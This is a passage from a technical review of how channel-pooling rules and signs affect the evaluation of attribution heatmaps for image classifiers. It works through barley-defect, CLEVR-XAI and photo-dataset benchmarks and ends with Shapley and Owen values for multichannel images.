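On pink fusarium, mean pooling's pixel-flipping score was more than twice that of either unsigned rule, max-absolute or L2. As pixels were flipped, the probability of the correct class averaged about 30% of its original value with mean pooling and about 70% with max-absolute pooling. Mean pooling compared poorly on ROC-AUC, however.

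Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT show the same reversal. For Integrated Gradients, for example, switching from mean to max-absolute pooling lowers the pixel-flipping score from 0.741 to 0.357 but raises the ROC-AUC from 0.765 to 0.975.

The mean's strong performance with plain gradients is a little surprising, since they aren't contributions, but the replacement colour may explain it. If the masked background is black, the image's mean colour is darker than most of the grain, so replacing a grain pixel with it lowers all three channels. The mean gradient measures sensitivity to this kind of change. If all the channels fall by about the same amount, ranking pixels by mean gradient is the same as ranking them by the predicted fall in the output. Max-absolute pooling would rank example pixel D first, although its gradients add up to −6 and darkening it would raise the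 output. This explanation is an inference, and a first-order estimate may be poor for such a large change in colour.

All four rules score between 0.214 and 0.224 on IROF, with standard errors of about 0.013, so IROF shows no reversal. The mean's advantage on pink fusarium therefore comes from picking individual pixels, and it disappears when the test averages the scores over a segment.

### Guided backpropagation goes the other way

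For guided backpropagation on pink fusarium, the pixel-flipping score rises from 0.100 with mean pooling to 0.388 with max, 0.431 with max-absolute and 0.432 with L2. For deconvolution, it rises from 0.028 with mean pooling to 0.260 with L2. Mean pooling keeps the sign and the net total, but this doesn't help every method.

A likely reason is that the sign of these scores has little to do with the class. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that guided backpropagation and deconvolution essentially recover part of the input image, regardless of the network's decision. If a map looks much the same for every class, its positive scores can't be evidence for one class over another. The size of the scores may still indicate edges and texture, and removing those could well disturb a classifier.

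Tětková and Hansen had already found low pixel-flipping scores for both methods on ImageNet and had given the same explanation. But the poor result for mean pooling doesn't hold for skinned grains, where guided backpropagation scores 0.507 with the mean and 0.560 with L2.

### Losing only the sign

Switching from mean to max-absolute pooling removes the sign from a gradient map and also replaces the average of three channels with a single channel. Attribution methods that give every channel of a pixel the same score separate these two effects. If all three scores are $s$, mean and max pooling both return $s$, while max-absolute and L2 pooling (in the study's root-mean-square form) both return $|s|$. Any difference between the two pairs therefore comes only from the loss of sign.

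LIME and SHAP are methods of this kind, and so is Occlusion in this study, because its window covers all three channels at once. Two of the LRP variants also treat the channels alike, because they use the "flat" rule in the network's first layer. RelevancePropagation.jl's *API Reference*, the documentation for a Julia package, gives the rule as

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{1}{n_k} R_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of inputs to neuron $k$. Each neuron divides its relevance equally among its inputs and ignores their values and weights. Zennit, which produced the study's LRP maps, likewise describes the rule as setting all parameters to one. A neuron with a 7 × 7 filter on a colour image has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 inputs, and each gets 1/147 of its relevance. The red, green and blue values at a pixel feed the same neurons, so they end up with the same score.

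One flat variant, EpsilonPlusFlat, passes only positive contributions back through the convolutional layers. The other, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat, gives positive contributions a weight of two and subtracts the negative ones. Each cell in the next table shows the score with the sign (mean pooling), followed by the score without it (max-absolute pooling).

| Method | Pixel-flipping, fusarium | Pixel-flipping, skinned | ROC-AUC, fusarium | ROC-AUC, skinned |
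|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.406, 0.336 | 0.835, 0.563 | 0.901, 0.963 | 0.809, 0.887 |
| SHAP | 0.091, 0.036 | 0.755, 0.545 | 0.592, 0.592 | 0.738, 0.772 |
| Occlusion | 0.490, 0.365 | 0.681, 0.522 | 0.726, 0.966 | 0.754, 0.905 |
| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.446, 0.407 | 0.658, 0.605 | 0.965, 0.982 | 0.908, 0.917 |
| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.391, 0.391 | 0.571, 0.568 | 0.825, 0.980 | 0.768, 0.906 |

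Losing the sign hurts pixel-flipping scores most clearly for LIME on skinned grains, where the score drops from 0.835 to 0.563. The standard errors are 0.011 and 0.015, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. Without the sign, segments that opposed the correct class move up the ranking, and removing them can raise that class's probability. IROF scores fall by similar amounts for LIME, from 0.821 to 0.557, and for SHAP, from 0.805 to 0.556, but occlusion's IROF score rises slightly, from 0.367 to 0.391.

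EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat's pixel-flipping score barely changes, so losing the sign doesn't always do measurable harm. The effect also depends on the classifier. For pink fusarium, losing the sign worsens the scores of LIME, SHAP and Occlusion by 0.055 to 0.125, far less than the 0.393 by which the gradients' score worsens from mean to max-absolute pooling. Most of that 0.393 probably comes from mixing the channels differently, which would make sense for a defect that shows up as a colour, although comparing different attribution methods can't prove it.

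On pink fusarium, SHAP oddly has the lowest pixel-flipping score when the sign is dropped but the highest IROF score of any single method when the sign is kept, 0.475. The study treats the whole background as one segment. If SHAP ranked that segment first in many images, most of the 20% of pixels flipped would be background, but IROF would use only one step to remove it. SHAP's low ROC-AUC on the same images fits this explanation.

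### Why unsigned maps match the marks better

Dropping the sign raises ROC-AUC in nine of the ten comparisons in the table and leaves the tenth unchanged. This may be because the background is masked. If background pixels score zero, every negative pixel inside the grain ranks below them, even when the annotator marked it. Taking the absolute value ranks those pixels above the background.

This is an inference, because Tětková and colleagues don't report the background scores. Gradient times input is exactly zero wherever a masked pixel enters the network as zero, but plain gradients need not be zero there.

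An invented image of 100 pixels shows how large the effect could be. Eighty pixels are background and score 0. The grain has ten marked and ten unmarked pixels. In each group, half the pixels score 1 and half score −1, so the map contains no information about which part of the grain has the defect.

With the signs kept, positive marked pixels beat the whole background and negative ones lose to it, so ROC-AUC is 0.5. With the signs removed, each marked pixel beats the 80 background pixels and ties with the 10 unmarked grain pixels:

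$$\frac{80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10}{90} = 0.944$$

An unsigned map can therefore nearly match the study's best results just by separating the grain from its background. Signed max pooling gets part of this benefit by making negative pixels rare. If seven-eighths of the grain pixels in each group were positive, the signed map would score 0.833.

Mixing the channels can't affect either of the two flat LRP variants, so they offer a partial check. EpsilonPlusFlat should return few negative scores, and dropping the sign raises its ROC-AUC by only 0.017 on pink fusarium and 0.009 on skinned grains. EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat subtracts negative contributions, and it gains 0.155 and 0.138. We would expect this difference if the gains came from negative pixels inside the grain.

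The results for mean-pooled gradients fit this explanation less well. If half the marked pixels were negative, the ROC-AUC should be near 0.5, but it is 0.731 and 0.707. Perhaps about three-quarters of the marked pixels had positive means, or the evaluation code set negative scores to zero, so that they tied with the background. Either would give the 100-pixel image an ROC-AUC of 0.722. The code is public, so someone could check.

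Relevance mass accuracy is another reason to interpret a high ROC-AUC cautiously. On pink fusarium with L2 pooling, gradients and EpsilonPlusFlat have similar ROC-AUCs (0.956 and 0.982), but only 12.8% of the gradient map's total lies inside the marks, compared with 48.5% for EpsilonPlusFlat. Switching between max-absolute and L2 pooling changes no method's mass accuracy here by more than 1.1 percentage points.

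### Similar averages on skinned grains

For plain gradients on skinned grains, the four average pixel-flipping scores are all between 0.504 and 0.548, but individual images differ greatly.

The published uncertainties are standard errors over 383 images, so multiplying them by $\sqrt{383} \approx 19.6$ gives the standard deviation across images. For Integrated Gradients with mean pooling, the average score is 0.495 and the standard deviation is about 0.025 × 19.6 = 0.49. That is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, so most images must have scored close to 0 or 1. With max-absolute pooling, the average is 0.528 but the standard deviation is only about 0.16, so most images scored near the middle of the range.

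The first pattern would appear if the network assigned nearly every altered picture to the same class. Images already in that class would score about 0 and the others about 1. Since each class makes up about half the images, the average would be near 0.5. In that case, a mean-pooled score of 0.5 would be very weak evidence about the quality of the map. LIME's 0.835 is much stronger evidence, since removing the pixels LIME ranked highest must have worked for many images of both classes.

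The same problem affects a result about the annotator's marks. When Tětková and colleagues used the marks as an attribution map, pixel-flipping gave 0.180 on pink fusarium and 0.499 on skinned grains. They suggest that the marks for skinned grains somehow follow the model's behaviour. That may be true, but one would also expect a score of 0.499 if the altered images all ended up in one class.

A random ranking would help settle this, but the study's tables don't include one. Rieger and Hansen tested a random ranking, as well as an edge detector that doesn't use the network. On photographs of skin lesions, the edge detector scored 30.3 on IROF, ahead of gradients at 25.7 and Integrated Gradients at 29.2.

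### Choosing the pooling rule first

Tětková and colleagues found no pooling rule that was best overall. They advise choosing a rule based on what the explanation should mean, then looking for an attribution method that performs well with that rule.

In pixel-flipping on pink fusarium, the best individual method depends on the pooling rule, so the order in which the two are chosen matters. Integrated Gradients does best with mean pooling (0.741), the LRP variant EpsilonGammaBox with max pooling (0.506), and guided backpropagation with max-absolute (0.431) and L2 (0.432). Someone who chose guided backpropagation for its L2 result and then switched to the mean to show signs would get a score of only 0.100. Its high L2 score is also weak evidence in its favor, given what Nie and colleagues showed about the method.

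The study doesn't quite follow this advice in its overall ranking, which combines results from all four pooling rules with tests of robustness and complexity. That ranking puts EpsilonPlusFlat first and gradients last for both defects, but gradients with mean pooling beat EpsilonPlusFlat at pixel-flipping on pink fusarium, 0.697 to 0.446. Readers who have already chosen a pooling rule will learn more from the results for that rule than from the combined ranking.

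The study also averages the maps of different methods, after converting each map's scores to a normal distribution with mean 0. This keeps the pixels in the same order but changes what zero means. If all of a map's scores are positive, about half become negative, so the sign of a converted score shows whether a pixel ranked high or low on its map, not whether it supported the class.

It is unclear how far these results apply to other images. The grain pictures are private for commercial reasons, so outsiders can run the code but can't reproduce the numbers. Both classifiers use the same architecture, and Tětková and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure for other data or models. One annotator marked the images and skipped those where the right area wasn't obvious. Grain experts usually judge the kernel as a whole, and an infected grain may look pinkish all over, so another annotator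 could reasonably have marked a different area.

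## Benchmark results: object masks, and signed against absolute gradients

Computer-rendered scenes avoid most of the uncertainty in human annotations, because the program that renders each image also records which pixels belong to which object. Arras and colleagues first posted CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark built on such scenes, in 2020. It tests whether an attribution map highlights the object a question is about.

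### Questions about rendered scenes

Each picture shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. It also has 100,000 complex questions, which can involve comparing or counting several objects. The network under test takes a picture and a question as input and outputs one of 28 answers. It answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The project's repository, *CLEVR-XAI* by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), has the pictures, questions and masks for download.

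For a simple question, the mask consists of the target object's visible pixels. It covers 428 of the picture's 16,384 pixels on average, or 2.6%. Let $G$ be the set of pixels in the mask, $K$ their number, $M_k$ the pooled score of pixel $k$, and $T_K$ the $K$ highest-scoring pixels in the picture. The two measures are

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{k \in G} M_k}{\sum_{k} M_k} \qquad\qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}$$

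The barley study also used mass accuracy. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask. A map that spread its scores evenly over all the objects would have a mass accuracy of only about 0.16, so highlighting every object isn't enough to score well on that measure.

Arras and colleagues used the masks on the assumption that the network relies on the object itself, although it could also use the shadows, which lie outside the masks. They checked this assumption with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object. Restricting the test to those questions raised the mass accuracy of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) only from 0.85 to 0.87, so the assumption seems reasonable for the other questions too.

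Negative scores can push mass accuracy above 1. If the scores inside the mask add up to 5 and those outside add up to −4, mass accuracy is 5 ÷ (5 − 4) = 5. The benchmark therefore leaves out the signed mean and the signed maximum.

### The ten pooling rules

Arras's *Code to evaluate XAI explanation methods* implements the first six rules in the table below, the same six that Osman's group had listed. The other four replace negative channel scores with zero before pooling. There are only four because the two sums and L1 give the same result once negative scores are set to zero. $R_c^+$ stands for $\max(0, R_c)$.

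| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the sum | $\lvert\sum_c R_c\rvert$ | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Positive part of the sum | $\max(0, \sum_c R_c)$ | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-absolute | $\max_c \lvert R_c\rvert$ | 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| L1 | $\sum_c \lvert R_c\rvert$ | 9 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_c R_c^2}$ | 5.20 | 8.49 | 5.20 | 8.12 |
| Squared L2 | $\sum_c R_c^2$ | 27 | 72 | 27 | 66 |
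| Max of positive scores | $\max_c R_c^+$ | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| L1 of positive scores | $\sum_c R_c^+$ | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| L2 of positive scores | $\sqrt{\sum_c (R_c^+)^2}$ | 5.20 | 6 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Squared L2 of positive scores | $\sum_c (R_c^+)^2$ | 27 | 36 | 0 | 2 |

Pixel C, which counted against the class in every channel, either disappears or looks exactly like A.

In Arras and colleagues' tests, squared L2 pooling gave the best mass accuracy, in some cases after removing the negative scores. Max-absolute pooling gave the best rank accuracy for every method that needed pooling. Arras and colleagues don't explain why it did better than L2, and they report only the best rule's results, so the margin is unknown.

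Integrated Gradients reached its best mass accuracy with the negative scores removed. Because squared L2 adds up squares, this means that a larger share of the squared positive scores than of the squared negative ones fell on the target object, so the sign carried some information about location. For several other methods the sign made no difference, because their best variants, such as squared gradients and the LRP variant that did best overall, return few or no negative scores.

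### Why squaring raises mass accuracy

Suppose a map has two pixels that score 3 inside the mask and four that score 1 outside it. The mass accuracy is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60. Squaring turns the scores into 9 and 1, which raises the mass accuracy to 18 ÷ 22 = 0.82. The rank accuracy is 1 both times because the pixels keep their order. The mass accuracy rises because the strongest pixels count for more, even though the map is no better at finding the object.

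Squaring can also lower the result. With four pixels of 2 inside the mask and one of 4 outside, mass accuracy falls from 0.67 to 0.50. In general, squaring helps when

$$\frac{\sum_{k\in G} M_k^2}{\sum_{k\in G} M_k} > \frac{\sum_{k\notin G} M_k^2}{\sum_{k\notin G} M_k}$$

The scores inside and outside the mask are averaged separately, with strong pixels counting for more. In the first example, the average is 3 inside and 1 outside.

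Raising the scores to higher and higher powers eventually makes the strongest pixel outweigh all the others. Mass accuracy then approaches 1 if that pixel is inside the mask and 0 if it isn't. The pointing game, another common localisation test, checks only that pixel.

The effect is large when the mask is small, because weak noise over thousands of background pixels adds up. In a hypothetical picture with the benchmark's average mask size, each of the 428 target pixels has a true score of 5 in every channel, the other 15,956 have true scores of zero, and every channel has independent noise with standard deviation 1.

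| Pooling rule | Approximate mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| Max-absolute | 0.11 |
| L2 | 0.13 |
| Squared L2 | 0.41 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 0.87 |

Rank accuracy is very close to 1 for all four rules, since almost every target pixel scores above all of the noise.

The reduction in the last row has been used in practice. For mass accuracy, the best version of the gradient method squared the derivatives and then applied squared L2 pooling, which squares them again and gives a sum of fourth powers. With this combination, gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.49 on the simple questions, so even that modest figure depends on heavy sharpening. The 0.49 isn't comparable with the 12.8% that Tětková's group found for gradients with ordinary L2 pooling.

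Rank accuracy doesn't have this problem. For plain gradients under max-absolute pooling, squaring the derivatives before pooling can't change the order of the pixels.

### Giving each method its best pooling rule

Arras and colleagues chose each method's pooling rule and other settings using the same simple questions on which they then reported its results. In machine learning this would normally be a serious fault, because it lets a method with many settings benefit from luck. Not counting the choice of pooling rule, SmoothGrad had up to 80 versions (five noise levels, four sample sizes and four formulas), while the plain gradient had two.

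They did this because there was no agreed pooling rule and because they wanted to compare the methods thoroughly, not to imitate ordinary use. They acknowledge that users usually have no masks to tune against, and say that an ideal method would need no tuning. They also kept the chosen settings for the complex questions, where the methods ranked in much the same order. This is a partial check, because the new questions were about the same pictures.

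With nearly 40,000 questions, luck is a minor concern. The more important objection is that the results show how well a method can do when its settings are chosen by someone who already knows the answer. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 on mass accuracy and 0.53 on rank accuracy with an average-colour baseline, but a user who followed common practice and chose a black baseline would have scored only 0.27 on both.

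The choice of pooling rule distorted the comparison less. On rank accuracy, max-absolute pooling was best for every pooled method, so using it throughout would have given the same table. On mass accuracy, the best rule for each method involved squaring.

Grad-CAM is the exception, because its map has only one channel and so was neither pooled nor squared. For large target objects, Grad-CAM and plain gradients both had a rank accuracy of 0.55, but mass accuracy was 0.29 for Grad-CAM and 0.82 for plain gradients. Squaring probably explains much of that gap. It can't explain Grad-CAM's poor results on small objects, where even its rank accuracy is low. The network's last convolutional layer has only a 7 × 7 grid, so one cell covers more pixels than a typical small object.

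Other processing steps can also change how well a method does. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) found that Integrated Gradients performed well after they smoothed its maps. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde (2023) explicitly searches for good settings as part of the evaluation, which includes CLEVR-XAI.

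Samek helped create both the benchmark and LRP, which raises a possible conflict of interest. BIFOLD's *Benchmarking neural network explanations* quotes him as "extremely happy" that LRP came out among the best. But LRP's lead doesn't seem to depend on favourable tuning. Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to applying one LRP rule in every layer, came second on both measures, with 0.80 and 0.69 against 0.85 and 0.72 for the best LRP variant.

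### Signed and absolute gradients

Comparing a map with an object mask tests where the map's scores fall, but not whether their signs are right. Kavak and Wachinger's comparison, from November 2026, includes a more direct test because two of its fifteen methods are the "Signed Gradient" and the "Absolute Gradient". The comparison uses three photo datasets (ImageNet, Oxford Pets and Flowers-102) and two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2.

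The deletion and insertion tests add up the three channels, so the absolute gradient gets L1 pooling and the signed gradient gets sum pooling. The comparison therefore changes the treatment of colour contrasts as well as the sign. Isolating the sign would require comparing the signed sum with its own absolute value.

Each cell below gives the signed result first and the absolute result second. Lower is better for deletion and class similarity, and higher is better for insertion.

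| Photographs and network | Deletion | Insertion | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1072, 0.1243 | 0.1055, 0.1615 | 0.3805, 0.4737 |
| ImageNet, PVT-v2-B2 | 0.3399, 0.3534 | 0.3223, 0.3051 | 0.6501, 0.6741 |
| Pets, ResNet-50 | 0.1793, 0.1970 | 0.1766, 0.3962 | 0.4418, 0.5350 |
| Pets, PVT-v2-B2 | 0.5239, 0.4683 | 0.4813, 0.6369 | 0.4438, 0.5624 |
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 0.0925, 0.1210 | 0.0932, 0.2210 | 0.5383, 0.5670 |
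| Flowers, PVT-v2-B2 | 0.2784, 0.4165 | 0.2866, 0.3533 | 0.4462, 0.5569 |

Signed gradients do better on deletion in five of the six rows, and absolute gradients do better on insertion in five. The ResNet-50 results suggest that this is not a trade-off between two useful kinds of map.

Both tests fill missing pixels with the same average colour, so deleting the top 30% of pixels leaves the same picture as inserting the bottom 70%. Reversing a ranking therefore swaps its deletion and insertion scores, apart from small effects of ties. If the two scores are equal, the pixels at the top of the ranking are no more useful to the network than those at the bottom.

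For signed gradients on ResNet-50, the two scores differ by less than 0.003 on all three sets of photographs, so in this test the sign was almost no help in identifying which pixels supported the class. On ImageNet, removing the most negative pixels first would give a deletion score of 0.1055, slightly better than the 0.1072 from removing the most positive first.

The advantage of signed over absolute gradients on deletion is weak evidence for keeping a gradient's sign. A signed ranking puts sensitive pixels at both ends and insensitive ones in the middle. Neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs, so removing either end leaves a speckled picture that may be hard for the network to recognise. The probability would then fall quickly in the deletion test and recover slowly in the insertion test. A random order would also have equal deletion and insertion scores on average, and would be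 a useful control, but it isn't one of the fifteen methods.

Absolute gradients score higher on insertion than on deletion in four of the six rows, as a useful ranking should. The exceptions are PVT-v2-B2 on ImageNet and on Flowers, where the pixels with the largest absolute gradients were less useful to the network than those with the smallest.

The results for gradient times input suggest that the sign is useful when it describes a pixel's contribution. Kavak and Wachinger scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so zero is a mid-grey, close to the average colour that replaces deleted pixels. The product of gradient and input therefore roughly estimates the effect of each replacement. Gradient times input beats both signed and absolute gradients on deletion in all six rows, scoring 0.0857 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and its insertion score is always higher than its deletion score. On ResNet-50,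 however, absolute gradients do clearly better on insertion, perhaps because they restore connected parts of an object.

### Class similarity and two identical measures

The last column of the table compares the map for the correct class with the map for a random other class. A result near 1 means the two maps are almost the same. Signed gradients are more class-sensitive than absolute gradients in all six rows. This test uses the three channels without pooling, so colour cancellation does not affect the result.

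Part of the result follows from dropping the sign, which makes opposite gradients for two classes identical. Absolute maps therefore tend to look more alike, even when the network treats the two classes quite differently.

Neither signed nor absolute gradients are better overall at localising objects. If the pointing game also uses the signed channel sum, as the description of the metrics states, signed gradients do better on PVT-v2-B2 and absolute gradients do better on ResNet-50, for both ImageNet and Pets. Guided backpropagation largely ignores the class, with a class similarity of 0.98 on ResNet-50, but its highest score on that model still falls inside the object in 84% of pictures on average.

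Two other measures, monotonicity correlation and the faithfulness estimate, give exactly the same values for signed and absolute gradients in every row. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both methods score 0.1557 on the first and 0.0864 on the second. These measures sort the individual colour values into 48 groups of 3,136, replace each group in turn and compare the attribution scores with the changes in the output. Results that match to four decimal places in six experiments are very unlikely to be chance. The code probably takes absolute values before sorting, which would make the two methods identical from that point on. Kavak and Wachinger don't state this, but anyone could check it in their public code. If so, neither measure can be used to judge whether the sign is useful.

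### Signs that cancel along a path

A second study from November 2026 also compares signed and unsigned versions of one method, but the cancellation happens at a different stage. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a method called ERIG. Like Integrated Gradients, it moves from a baseline to the input in small steps. At each step $k$, it takes the change in the output, $\delta f^{(k)}$, and divides it among all the input values:

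$$R_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)} \qquad\qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp\big((g_i^{(k)})^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j^{(k)})^2/\tau\big)}$$

Here $g_i^{(k)}$ is the derivative for input value $i$ at that step, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour large derivatives. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the method still satisfies completeness. An ERIG score can still be negative, because the output may fall during some steps. The signed variant multiplies each weight by the sign of the derivative.

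Suppose two input values, one on the object and one in the background, have equal weights, and the output rises by 2 in each of two steps. ERIG gives each value 1 + 1 = 2. If the object's derivative is positive in both steps, while the background's is positive in the first and negative in the second, the signed variant gives 2 to the object and 1 − 1 = 0 to the background. These scores add up to 2, although the output rose by 4, so the signed variant loses completeness.

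This cancellation happens within a single colour value as the picture changes along the path. It differs from the cancellation in pixel B, where sum pooling gives zero because red cancels green. Here the background value is already zero before the channels are pooled, so no pooling rule can recover it. The experiment is closer to choosing between averaging signed and squared gradients in SmoothGrad than to choosing how to pool channels.

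Myana and colleagues tested both versions on six networks. These are their results for ResNet-101, and every difference is in the same direction on the other five.

| Measure | ERIG | Signed variant |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | 0.1617 | 0.2506 |
| Pixel F1 (higher is better) | 0.2419 | 0.3469 |
| Pixel accuracy (higher is better) | 0.6580 | 0.5239 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.4893 | 0.3112 |
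| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.3270 | 0.7003 |

Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the area that either covers. Pixel F1 balances the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the object against the share of the object that the map highlights. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that the map classifies correctly as object or background.

Myana and colleagues suggest that object pixels tend to push the output in a consistent direction along the path, while the direction varies for background pixels. Cancellation would then remove the background. It would also remove some pixels that the network responds to, which would explain the worse deletion result. The signed variant is also less stable, because a tiny change in the image can flip the sign of a derivative close to zero.

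Some of the signed variant's gain in overlap may come from highlighting a larger area. The test scales each map to between 0 and 1, applies 19 cut-offs and averages the results. Objects cover roughly 37% of these photographs, judging by a method that highlights almost nothing and still gets 63% of the pixels right. An uninformative map that highlighted everything at half the cut-offs and nothing at the rest would therefore have an overlap of about 0.19, more than ERIG's 0.16. Its pixel accuracy would be about 0.50, close to the signed variant's 0.52. The signed variant still beats this map on all three localisation measures, so it carries some information about where the object is.

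## Images with many channels: separate maps, and when a channel sum is exact

Knowing which channel the evidence at a pixel came from matters much more when the channels are different physical measurements than when they are the red, green and blue of a photograph, where few people ask. Each of the 27,000 satellite images in EuroSAT, a dataset for classifying land use, has 13 bands, from visible light to short-wave infrared. A brain scan for a suspected tumour usually consists of several magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) sequences, which use different scanner settings to bring out different properties of the tissue.

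Suppose near-infrared contributes 6 to the output at one pixel, short-wave infrared contributes 6 at another, and every other score is zero. All four pooling rules give the two pixels the same value, because the result doesn't depend on which channel a score came from. But healthy vegetation reflects near-infrared strongly and burned ground reflects short-wave infrared, so the pixels hold different evidence. Summing each channel over the whole image shows that both bands mattered, but not where.

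### Channels in different units

A gradient's units depend on its channel. The derivative is measured in output per unit of reflectance for a reflectance band and in output per degree for a temperature band. Max-absolute pooling compares these two quantities at every pixel and L2 pooling adds their squares, but neither operation has a physical meaning.

Take an invented model that scores burned land as

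$$f = 4r + 0.1T$$

where $r$ is short-wave infrared reflectance, as a fraction, and $T$ is surface temperature in degrees Celsius. One pixel has a reflectance of 0.3 and a temperature of 30, against a baseline of 0.1 and 20. The next table shows what happens if someone records the same reflectance in percent and adjusts the model's weight to match.

| | Reflectance as a fraction | Reflectance in percent |
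|---|---|---|
| Gradients for reflectance and temperature | 4 and 0.1 | 0.04 and 0.1 |
| Max-absolute pooling of the gradients | 4, from reflectance | 0.1, from temperature |
| L2 pooling of the gradients | 4.00 | 0.11 |
| Contributions of reflectance and temperature | 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.8 and 1.0 |

The model's output is the same in both columns, but the "most important" channel under max-absolute pooling changes from reflectance to temperature. Summing the raw gradients is no better, because it adds a change in output per unit of reflectance to a change in output per degree.

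A contribution is the derivative multiplied by a distance from the baseline in the same channel's units, so the units cancel and leave an amount of output. That makes contributions comparable across channels, provided the baseline is the same physical state each time. The pixel's temperature contributes 3 when measured from zero degrees Celsius but 30.3 when measured from zero kelvin, so setting the baseline to "zero" doesn't guarantee the same physical state.

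Researchers who want to pool gradients can first divide each channel by its standard deviation over the training images. The derivative then gives the change in output per standard deviation, which is at least the same kind of quantity in every channel. This scaling also makes the heatmap depend on how varied the training images were, so the caption should mention it.

### Does the sum equal the pixel's effect?

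Contributions share a unit, so adding them makes sense, but their sum doesn't necessarily equal the change in output from removing the pixel. An example with two pixels is enough to show this.

The model uses two channels of pixel G, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and one channel of pixel H, $b$. An input is "present" if it has its observed value and "absent" if a baseline value has replaced it. The output is 1 if all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise.

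Game theorists would call the three inputs players and ask how to divide the payoff of 1 among them. The usual answer is the Shapley value. *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019) explains the idea with a jigsaw puzzle that is worth something only when complete. Rewarding each piece for the value it adds would give everything to whichever piece came last. Shapley's solution was to average over all the orders in which the pieces could arrive, which gives them equal shares. For a player $i$ among $n$ players, with $v(S)$ the payoff when only the players in $S$ are present,

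$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ arrive before $i$ in a random order.

In the example, whichever input is added last raises the output from 0 to 1. Each input is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3, and the channel sum for G is 2/3. If G and H are each treated as a single player, each gets 1/2. Removing G from the complete image lowers the output by 1.

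G's effect is therefore 2/3, 1/2 or 1, depending on the question. Its channel sum is 2/3 because G supplied two of the three necessary inputs. If the model needed all 13 bands at G and only one at H, that sum would rise to 13/14, even though the model would still need both pixels.

Integrated Gradients has the same property. If each input goes from 0 at the baseline to 1, we can write the model as $f = a_1 a_2 b$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the path, the derivative with respect to each input is $\alpha^2$, which averages 1/3 over the path. G's pooled score is again 2/3, and the map satisfies completeness. Gradient times input gives each input a score of 1, so G gets 2, which is twice the effect of removing G.

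If the model instead needs $b$ and at least one of $a_1$ and $a_2$, it still needs both pixels, and removing G still lowers the output by 1. But $a_1$ now changes the output only if it arrives after $b$ and before $a_2$, which happens in one of the six orders. The Shapley values of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$ are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so G's channel sum falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Ma and colleagues use this pair of games to prove that summed Shapley values can differ between two models that treat whole pixels identically.

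If the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel, the Shapley values or Integrated Gradients scores of a pixel's channels add up exactly to the effect of removing that pixel, however the channels interact. Convolutional networks rarely meet this condition because they combine neighbouring pixels from the first layer onwards.

### Keeping each pixel's channels together

The Owen value is a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes a two-step calculation. The groups first play a game among themselves and receive Shapley values. Each group then divides its value among its members.

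If each pixel is a group, its channels must arrive consecutively. That leaves four orders in the example: $a_1 a_2 b$, $a_2 a_1 b$, $b a_1 a_2$ and $b a_2 a_1$. In the original game, $b$ comes last in two of them and $a_1$ and $a_2$ in one each, so the Owen values are 1/4 for $a_1$, 1/4 for $a_2$ and 1/2 for $b$. G's channel sum is 1/2, which equals its value as a single player. The Owen values are the same in the modified game.

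*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such measures, notes that the Owen value reduces to the Shapley value if every player is alone in its group. This is the case for a greyscale image, which has only one channel and so needs no channel sum.

Most uses of Owen values on images group pixels rather than channels. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) divides a picture into an object and its background, then divides those into smaller segments. Grouping reduces computation. *ShapBPT* (2026), which also uses a hierarchy of regions, gives an example with six players in groups of two, three and one. Computing the Owen value of a player in the group of two takes 8 before-and-after comparisons, compared with 32 for its ordinary Shapley value.

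Owen values make the channel sum consistent with the pixel's share, but they don't give the effect of removing the pixel from the image, because the share of 1/2 is an average that also counts cases where H is absent and G has no effect.

### Spectral-Spatial Interpretation

Ma and colleagues' method, Spectral-Spatial Interpretation (SSI), leaves the rest of the image as it is. It divides the picture into a grid and, for each cell, considers only a game among that cell's own channels. Let $z_g(R)$ be the model's output when cell $g$ keeps the channels in $R$, the baseline replaces its other channels, and every other cell is intact. The score for channel $c$ is its Shapley value in this small game:

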